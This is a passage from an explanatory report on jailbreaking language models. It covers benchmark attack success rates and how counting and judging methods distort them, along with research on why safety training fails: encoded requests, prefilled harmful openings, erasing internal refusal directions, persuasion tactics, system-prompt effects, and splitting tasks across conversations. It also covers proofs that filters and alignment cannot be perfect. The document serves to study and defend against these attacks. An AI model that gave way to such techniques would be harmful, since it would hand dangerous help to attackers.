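A model with a low score on single messages could score much higher in conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally strong on single messages, at 2.19% and 2.74%. Over several messages, Claude's score rose to 11.16% and GPT-5.4's to 24.68%. Two other models' scores rose by more than 54 percentage points. All three of Amazon's Nova models, however, were easier to break with a single message than over several.

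A model's settings can affect how easily it is jailbroken as much as the choice of model does. Grok 4.1 Fast has an optional reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. The success rate of jailbreak attempts spread over several messages was almost 45 percentage points lower with this mode on. Someone using an app built on the model normally can't tell which setting the developer chose.

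MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes tests for AI systems, has so far restricted its jailbreak benchmark to single messages. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, first in plain form and then rewritten with eleven known types of jailbreak. They report the difference as a "resilience gap":

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers under attack.

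Across all eight models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap was about 21 points for models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, though there were only three of them. Because a model may answer many harmful requests without any jailbreak, a single score would mix that weakness with its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Measuring the gap separates the two.

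Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreak prompts than to the plain ones. The style of a jailbreak may have triggered refusals whatever the request contained, the rewritten requests may have been too hard for the models to interpret, or the judges may have made mistakes. Maple and colleagues could not tell which, and they recommend reading such scores alongside tests of ability, because a model that does nothing useful would also score as safe.

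Attacks on an open-weight model can succeed far more often than the 18.65% average. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. One publicly available jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked without changes.

The models and requests differed, which could explain part of the contrast. The MLCommons figure is also an average over eleven types of attack, including weak ones that a real attacker has no reason to keep using. The success rate of the best available attack is more informative than the average for someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. The leaderboard excludes open-weight models for now while FAR.AI works out a suitable standard. Gleave said his team had never needed more than a few hours to break one.

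### How one model can score 2% or 60%

Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests 45 times, and each try has a 2% chance of success. The tester can expect 90 harmful answers from the 4,500 attempts. If the attack success rate means the share of attempts that work, the model scores 2%.

If the score instead means the share of requests that the attacker eventually unlocks, the same model with the same answers scores about 60%. The chance that all 45 tries at one request fail is 0.98<sup>45</sup>, or about 40%, so the attacker unlocks about 60 of the 100 requests.

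A reader cannot convert one score into the other without knowing how the successes were spread across the requests. If all 90 harmful answers had come from two very easy requests, the attacker would have succeeded on only 2 of the 100 requests, and both methods would give 2%.

Published figures differ in what they count as an attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of attempts broke a model in a public contest in November 2026, and it counts every message from a participant as an attempt. Franco's study counts a whole tree search, with all its revised prompts, as one attempt. His 5.02% for Fable 5 is therefore not directly comparable to Gray Swan's 2.8%, because it is a rate per search rather than per message.

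The number of tries can even change which attack appears to be better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open-weight models. On one model, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request beat one based on fictional scenes by 32 percentage points. The researchers then allowed both attacks at most five answers per request, which gave the fictional-scene attack more tries than before and the rewording attack fewer. Under that limit, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

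The choice of judge can matter even more. The oldest method searches an answer for refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into less widely spoken languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by this method, but only 2.7% of the time according to a stricter AI judge that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues checked 50 of one model's answers and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

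Newer models have made the phrase search even less reliable. Gleave noted that OpenAI now trains its models to respond to some dangerous requests with a safe alternative. A model asked how to build explosives may reply with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians, which contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker. Conversely, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks in a sample that Franco read began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted.

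AI judges handle such cases better, but they disagree with one another. When Franco's five judges reviewed the same set of apparent successes, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The number of votes required changes the results too:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
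| At least four of five | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 ranks strongest under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough, but much stronger if the judges must be unanimous. Judges also err in different directions. The MLCommons judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, while FAR.AI's missed almost a quarter of the successful attacks.

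An answer correctly judged harmful may still not help anyone. FAR.AI checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Some earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less competent. In one experiment described in the Cognitive Revolution interview, accuracy fell by as much as 92% when researchers jailbroke a model that had been trained to refuse mathematics questions. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss of accuracy in newer models, which agrees with the UK institute's results. Inaccuracy is therefore a poor reason to discount high success rates on current models.

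The Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks on criteria much like those in Anthropic's severity scale. Such grades would convey more than a percentage alone, but testers would still have to agree on how to count tries and judge answers.

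### Whether known defences would close the gaps

FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack with a known defence. Alongside the leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. The recommended defences include filters on prompts and answers, monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's.

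The best evidence for this claim is that two of the four models withstood all 1,500 attacks. Their developers have publicly described many of the defences they use, so other companies know roughly what to build.

The results within each company support the same conclusion. FAR.AI also sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often an outer safeguard blocked them before the model wrote anything. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that safeguard blocked nearly all the biology requests but none of the cyber requests. The attacks then produced universal jailbreaks in cyber but none in biology. Google evidently had a working defence for biology and had not extended it to cyber.

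The two strong models reached the same result in different ways. Fable 5's outer layer blocked all the plain requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's outer layer blocked less than 3% of the plain chemical requests, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have done most of the blocking there. The data do not show which of these layers mattered most. FAR.AI did not add a defence to Grok or Gemini and repeat the attacks, which would have been the most direct test of its claim.

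Known defences can also be slow and costly to put in place. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated improvement. The leaderboard scored models only on harmful requests, so a model that blocked everything would have received a perfect score. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. He thinks such wide safety margins can work in biology but not in cybersecurity, because malicious code closely resembles ordinary code and AI companies earn much of their money from programming.

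FAR.AI's data therefore support the more limited claim that developers can use existing methods to block this collection of fixed attacks in these five domains. The data do not show that these methods would stop an adaptive attacker, and Franco's results suggest that some narrow jailbreaks would remain.

The weaker developers appear to have improved since July. In August, the security company F5 put Grok 4.5 last in its own ranking, in *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). A later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, put Grok 4.7 High third. Gray Swan tested Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November and estimated that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting past its safeguards on chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance on biological weapons, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

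These figures cannot be compared with FAR.AI's prices because the attacks and the definitions of success are different. FAR.AI has said it will update the leaderboard as new models come out. Running the same 1,500 attacks on the newer Grok and Gemini models would show whether the companies have closed the gaps FAR.AI found in July.

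## Experiments on why safety training gives way

Attack success rates measure how often jailbreaks work but not why. To look for causes, researchers run experiments that change one thing, such as a phrase in the prompt or a value inside the model, and hold the rest constant. Most of these experiments test refusal training alone, without the classifiers that commercial products also use. Many use small open-weight models because outside researchers can inspect and alter their internal calculations.

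### Training aims that conflict

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an explanation that researchers still use, which they called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict. For instance, the prompt may include harmless-looking instructions about the answer's format that the model cannot follow if it refuses in its usual way. Because training has penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions, these instructions make it more likely to answer.

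Any odd addition to a prompt might confuse a model, so the researchers compared their jailbreaks with near-copies that removed the conflict. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. One jailbreak asked GPT-4 to open its answer in a way that fitted badly with a refusal. GPT-4 complied with seven of the 32 requests, compared with two when the opening was a neutral greeting. Another jailbreak imposed style rules that excluded typical refusals. GPT-4 complied with eight requests under those rules and none when they were reversed. The numbers are small, but the conflict seems to have mattered, not just the extra text.

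Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve this. The training method behind GPT-4 rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original text predictions. Safety therefore competed with those predictions even during safety training, whatever the model's size. This argument is based on how developers train models and does not prove mathematically that some jailbreak must exist.

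Current assistants still have to be helpful as well as safe, and Xu and colleagues attribute the success of many manipulative prompts to models' general tendency to help and follow instructions. This explanation is an interpretation of attack results, not a finding from new matched comparisons. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described competing objectives as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for safeguard failures as poorly understood.

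### Abilities that refusal training does not reach

Wei and colleagues' other explanation is what they called mismatched generalisation. A model's original training text contains many languages, file formats and codes, but refusal training uses far less data, most of it in ordinary prose. The model may therefore understand a request written in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

They tested this by converting requests into a common text encoding that people cannot easily read. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 34% of the encoded requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%, although they had answered almost none of the plain ones. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave forbidden answers to only 3%, but 91% of its responses were unclear, and it could not follow harmless encoded requests either. The newer models were vulnerable to this attack because they were capable enough to follow encoded requests.

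Training a model against one known attack did not protect it from others. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that came with a role-play jailbreak, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request in the same format. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks worked. On a separate set of 317 requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked for 96% of requests against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

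*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports evidence of mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine several known techniques. The extent of the problem varies by model. In 2026, prompts that used fixed formulas to disguise or reframe requests still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's tests, but almost never worked on Claude Fable 5 in Franco's. Developers can evidently protect against familiar disguises, at least when they add outer safeguards to refusal training.

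An unfamiliar form of input also does not help an attacker if the model cannot handle it. One small model, for example, often just translated Nguyen and colleagues' requests back into English.

### A change concentrated in the first few words

Refusal training may also be weak because it changes only a small part of each answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two open-weight chatbots, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models, the versions from before safety training.

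The researchers took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer. They gave both versions of a model the request and then the answer, one token at a time. At each position *k*, they compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to every possible next token *w*, using a measure called KL divergence:

*D*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*<sub>trained</sub>(*w*) × log(*P*<sub>trained</sub>(*w*) / *P*<sub>base</sub>(*w*)).

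The divergence is zero if the two versions make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose the base model gives a 10% chance to tokens that would start a refusal, and the trained model gives them 95%. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is about 2.0. If, twenty tokens later, the chance of a refusal is 1% in the base model and 2% in the trained model, the divergence is about 0.004.

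Qi and colleagues found that the trained chatbot diverged from its base model much more over the first few tokens of an answer than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chatbot continued it much as the base model would have. They called this shallow safety alignment.

A second experiment showed that the opening words of a refusal could prevent most harmful answers by themselves. The Llama chatbot began 96% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers made the base models, which had no refusal training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let them continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who write those words rarely go on to give the instructions. Refusal training could therefore get nearly perfect scores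 just by making such openings likely.

The usual training methods give a model little reason to learn more than this. People who write example answers almost never start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. When developers later score the model's own answers, it already opens with a refusal, so it produces few harmful beginnings for them to penalise. The probability of a whole harmful answer is

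*P*(first token) × *P*(rest of the answer, given the first token).

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second is still one. The model then looks safe until something gets it past the first token.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chatbot continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. They then trained it on 256 examples of answers that began harmfully but turned into refusals, and the rate fell to 2.8%. The drop suggests that the model was vulnerable probably in part because its original safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of an answer. Someone who runs an open-weight model can choose how its answer begins. A user of an ordinary chat product usually cannot, but can write a prompt that makes a compliant opening more likely.

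Recent open-weight models still show this weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports harmful answers from all 50 models tested, including recent ones that reason before answering. Success rates vary widely, and better training can lower them. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a new training method reduced the average across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) repeats the token-by-token measurement on a model that assesses each request before deciding whether to answer. The divergence peaks around that decision instead of at the first tokens, so shallowness results from common training methods and is not inherent to language models.

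The first words of an answer also seem to have less influence on the rest of it in some current models than they did in Llama 2. Some of the jailbroken answers that Franco read opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the harmful material.

### Refusal as a signal inside the model

Other researchers have looked for where in a model's internal calculations a refusal is determined. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list in a series of layers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept such as politeness may correspond to a direction in that space, so that points further along it represent politer text.

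Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for such a direction in 13 open-weight chatbots with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions.

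They did this at several layers and token positions, then tested the resulting directions on separate instructions and chose the one that affected refusal most while changing other behaviour least.

Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the interventions could both reduce and increase refusals.

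Erasing a direction requires access to the model's internals, unlike jailbreaking with a prompt. But Arditi and colleagues found that one type of jailbreak prompt, a request followed by a computer-generated string, suppressed the same signal. Differently worded jailbreaks may therefore work by weakening the same internal process.

Even in the original experiments, removing the one direction did not always stop models from refusing. With it removed, the largest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which contained safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference to how often the altered Qwen models gave harmful answers.

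Later studies found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, let an optimisation program search for directions that controlled refusal, instead of just subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found several directions that worked independently of one another. They also found whole cones of directions. A cone here contains every combination

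λ<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>*n*</sub>*b*<sub>*n*</sub>

of some basic directions *b*, where no weight λ is negative and at least one is above zero. Any direction inside the cone can control refusal.

Their search also showed that the direction given by the difference between averages captures more than refusal. Erasing it lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 61.1 to 52.8, while erasing the direction found by the search lowered the score only to 56.7.

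A year later, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, unclear questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The researchers measured how closely the categories' directions aligned, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but distinct.

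Strengthening any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the unclear or impossible requests. These results are consistent with a shared mechanism that controls whether the model refuses, with additional features for different reasons and styles.

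Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful, so a monitor that reads activations might be able to detect these requests.

Researchers continue to find refusal directions in newer small models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) extracts one each from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checks that adding or removing each one changes that model's behaviour as expected. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra because the companies do not release their parameters.

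### Ordinary persuasion

Some experiments need no access to a model's internals. In *Call Me A Jerk*, a preliminary study, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania tested whether the persuasion tactics that salespeople and fundraisers use on humans also work on chatbots. In 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, these tactics raised the share of objectionable requests the model complied with from about 33% to 72%.

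The group then ran a larger and stricter study on three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, asked the models how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination 500 times:

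3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

An AI judge scored each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion.

| Principle | What the prompt adds | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Agreement to a milder request first | 47% | 83% |
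| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A suggestion that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to be returned | 24% | 31% |

All 21 pairings of a model with a principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The effects depended heavily on how the researchers worded each principle, so the table does not establish which one is strongest. Compliance in the controls also varied with wording, from 19% to 57%, a much wider spread than the average effect of persuasion.

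The overall rates are also a poor guide to how often these models help people make drugs. After a pilot test, the researchers dropped substances that the models always refused or always helped with. An effect is easiest to detect with the borderline requests that remained, but it may be smaller for requests that models refuse firmly. The scale measured how specific an answer was, not whether the chemistry would work.

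Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn these social patterns from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and keep their commitments. Developers then reward polite and cooperative answers, which may strengthen the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the exact cause. The commitment result could also have a simpler explanation, since that prompt put an earlier, fully compliant answer into the conversation, and a text predictor tends to continue a pattern it has already started.

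Reasoning offered limited protection. The models sometimes identified the tactic in their working notes (for example, "The user is trying to butter me up"), but persuasion still raised compliance by an average of 16 percentage points. The increase was nearly 40 points in the preliminary study, but that study used a different model and included an easier request, to insult the user, so the comparison cannot show how much reasoning helped.

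In Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, Meincke said people can get past protections with "basic persuasion techniques". His data support this for borderline requests to these three models. Results are mixed for newer, better protected models. Franco's one-time persuasion attack rarely worked on Claude Fable 5 but succeeded far more often on Fable 5.1. Franco's study had no matched control prompts, so it does not show how much the persuasion contributed to either result.

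### Instructions that have nothing to do with safety

If small differences in wording matter this much, a model's resistance may also depend on instructions that no attacker wrote. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this by keeping the jailbreak prompts fixed and changing only the system prompt. They define an operational state as the condition that earlier context creates in a model, and write the attack success rate as

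ASR(*m*, *a*, *s*),

where *m* is the model, *a* the attack and *s* the state. Most tests report the rate for a single default state.

The researchers used seven open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, three established attacks and 50 harmful requests. They put the models in different states with system prompts describing five personality traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. None of these prompts mentioned harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request in every state.

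The personality described in the system prompt could greatly change how often a jailbreak succeeded. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) in the model's default state, but on 29 (58%) when the prompt described a conscientious person. The success rate of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% when the prompt described an agreeable person. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default.

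Everyday job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues tested 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as English tutor and data analyst. With one attack, all 15 raised Llama-2-7B's rate from its default of 2% to between 10% and 86%. On the larger Llama-2-13B, which had a default rate of 14%, the same roles produced rates between 4% and 64%.

No personality was reliably safe. The conscientious prompt that made Llama-2-7B so vulnerable to one attack did not change how well another worked. Results also depended on the exact wording of the description. For Llama-2-13B, the original description of an agreeable person lowered the attack success rate from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. The original result therefore does not show that an agreeable assistant is harder to jailbreak.

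The most dramatic result also depended on the choice of harmful requests. The attack that had gone from 2% to 58% against Llama-2-7B failed on every request from two other collections, in every state. The researchers scored those collections by searching for refusal phrases, a cruder method, but this does not explain the difference, because success on the original requests also rose from 2% to 56% when scored that way. Some models hardly changed because the attack worked on more than 90% of requests in every state.

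Park and colleagues also found that Llama-2-13B's activations just before it answered could be used to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. Given one successful and one failed jailbreak, a simple statistical test trained on these activations ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. States whose activations lay further towards the "success" end also had higher success rates. The researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the results changed, so unlike Arditi and colleagues, they do not claim to have found a cause.

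The study did not include any current commercial model. Results varied among the Wharton control prompts, and Cisco found that the reasoning setting affected Grok 4.1 Fast's results. Both findings suggest that newer models are also sensitive to context, but neither test changed only an unrelated system prompt. Repeating the experiment on current models would be simple, because developers who build on them can normally write their own system prompts.

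### What small and older models can show about current ones

Much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), for example, traces how a forced opening overrides refusal in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Such work can show that a mechanism exists and how it operates, but not how strong it is in a much larger model with different safety training.

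There are reasons to expect some of these findings to carry over to other models. Developers still generally train a model on a large body of text first and add refusals later, and several of the weaknesses follow from that order. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in models whose sizes differed by a factor of 40. The Wharton group found that persuasion worked on models from three companies.

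A larger model can be more or less vulnerable than a smaller one, depending on the attack. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, while encoded requests worked only on GPT-4, the more capable model. Testing only GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore have overestimated GPT-4's vulnerability to role-play and missed its vulnerability to encoded requests.

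In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) asked whether known models can help predict a new model's weaknesses. They collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers and placed models with similar answers close together on a mathematical map. They then predicted how often attacks would succeed against a new model by combining the attack success rates for its neighbours on the map with the results of a few direct tests.

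With 50 test prompts instead of 2,622, this method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. Much of that accuracy came from testing the new model directly. On average, these direct tests received 84% of the weight in the prediction with 50 prompts, but only 17% with a single prompt. Results from other models therefore help most when a tester has hardly examined the new one. Even an accurate forecast of how often the new model fails would not show which mechanism caused the failures.

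Direct evidence of why safety training gives way in current commercial models would have to come mainly from their developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have both the base and safety-trained versions of their models, so they could run Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison and publish the results without releasing any parameters.

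## Mathematical arguments that some prompt will always work

Experiments can show that one prompt jailbreaks one model, but not whether every future model can be jailbroken. Several groups have tried to answer that question with proofs. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the safeguard or the attacker, and some of these assumptions fit real chatbots better than others.

### A prompt as evidence

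Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about the language model itself, without any outer safeguards. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

*P* = α*P*<sub>bad</sub> + (1 − α)*P*<sub>good</sub>.

Here *P* gives the probability of any piece of text, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Such parts could come from the training text, which includes both abusive and polite writing. In this picture, refusal training makes α small.

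A prompt changes the weights. If the bad part was more likely than the good part to produce the text so far, the model's continuation will lean towards the bad part. The calculation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence:

odds of the bad part after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × *P*<sub>bad</sub>(prompt)/*P*<sub>good</sub>(prompt).

Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are each twice as likely under the bad part as under the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the bad part relative to the good one.

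| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad part | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | About 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 20 | About 1 to 1 | 51% |
| 27 | About 134 to 1 | 99.3% |

For most of the prompt almost nothing seems to happen, and then the model's behaviour changes within a few sentences.

The theorem generalises this example. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good). They assume that α is above zero and that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that each new sentence typical of the bad part favours it over the good part by more than β on average, measured by KL divergence, the measure Qi and colleagues used to compare chatbots with their base models. Under these conditions, some prompt of about

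(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences will bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be any small positive number. In the example, β is log 2, or about 0.69. With ε set at 0.01, the formula gives 29 sentences.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, training that made the bad part a thousand times rarer would force the attacker to write only ten more sentences. The guarantee disappears only if α is exactly zero.

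Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to some common precautions. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attacker has to write more, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become evidence for the good part, and the attacker has to outweigh them. These two results need somewhat stronger assumptions. A developer can also generate several answers and show the user only the best one. Choosing among 100 answers would add about seven sentences to the attacker's prompt in the example.

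### Whether real models fit the mixture

Anyone can split a probability distribution into a worse part and a better part, so treating a model's output as such a mixture assumes very little. The other two conditions are more demanding. The bad part must stay bad after every possible prompt, and the two parts must remain distinguishable however long the prompt is. A model that learned to refuse whenever a prompt looked manipulative might not meet the first of these two conditions.

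Nobody knows how to extract the bad part of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chatbot, to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. They then fed text written by the copy to the original chatbot. Their fitted numbers predicted that the original's behaviour would change after about three sentences, and it did change at about that length. The chatbot's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

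Across the behaviours they tested, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. The starting weight of the bad part was therefore between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. But each sentence multiplied the odds by at least 148, compared with two in the example, which explains why so few sentences were enough.

The same experiment on the model before its safety training gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

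These results show that the mixture can describe one older model fairly well on personality and opinion. The experiments did not cover requests for dangerous technical help. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, while a usable set of instructions needs many sentences. An attacker on a commercial chatbot also cannot access the bad part of the mixture and would have to find a good enough substitute.

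*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a different kind of proof. It assumes that a mathematical description of the model's behaviour varies very smoothly with the input (technically, that it is real-analytic). If two such functions agree exactly throughout a small region, they agree everywhere in the connected space around it. A model therefore cannot exactly match one ideal on harmful requests and a different ideal on harmless ones.

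The theorem shows only that no model can meet both ideals exactly. It does not rule out a model that comes very close to both, with errors too small for any attacker to use. The proof also treats inputs as points in a continuous space, while a user can send only whole tokens.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes what the model writes and does not cover outside filters, which can stop an answer from reaching the user. If a classifier caught every harmful answer, the product would never deliver one, whatever the model's value of α. Other researchers have therefore asked whether a perfect filter could exist.

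### Filters that have to judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave three arguments that no filter can reliably catch all harmful output. The first applies to computer code. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. Being malware is such a property, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into malicious and harmless.

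Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory and chatbots handle texts of limited length. They argue that the problem remains hard in practice, as decades of work on virus detection suggest. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify. Such a filter would stop the malware but would also block many harmless programs.

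*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) bases a similar impossibility argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is about truths that a given checking procedure cannot prove. Neither theorem shows how often a filter would fail on the requests people actually send.

The second argument concerns disguised answers. A harmful text is still harmful in code if the reader can decode it. If a filter can check only the answer and has no information about which codes the user can read, any harmless-looking text could be a harmful one in code. A filter that must block every text that might carry a forbidden meaning would therefore have to block everything. The only other consistent policy is to allow everything.

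This proof assumes that the model can apply any such code without mistakes, which the models of 2023 could not do. It also applies only to filters that examine the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not cover filters that read the prompt and the answer together, and they did not consider monitoring the model's internal calculations.

Their third argument, which needs no code, is that a harmful output can be made up of harmless parts, which a user can request in separate conversations. A filter that checks one conversation at a time then has no reason to block any of the answers. Testers did something similar with Claude Fable 5.1 when they split tasks into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually.

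An attacker who works this way must already know how the parts fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that supplies the letters of the alphabet. Those letters are enough to write any forbidden document, but a user who could arrange them correctly would already know what it says. The danger therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in getting the parts rather than in assembling them.

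Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful answers as a computer security problem. Security engineers often handle problems they can't fully solve by monitoring users and controlling access. Developers could also make a model safe by allowing only prompts and answers approved in advance, but the model would then be nearly useless.

### The cost of limiting what leaks

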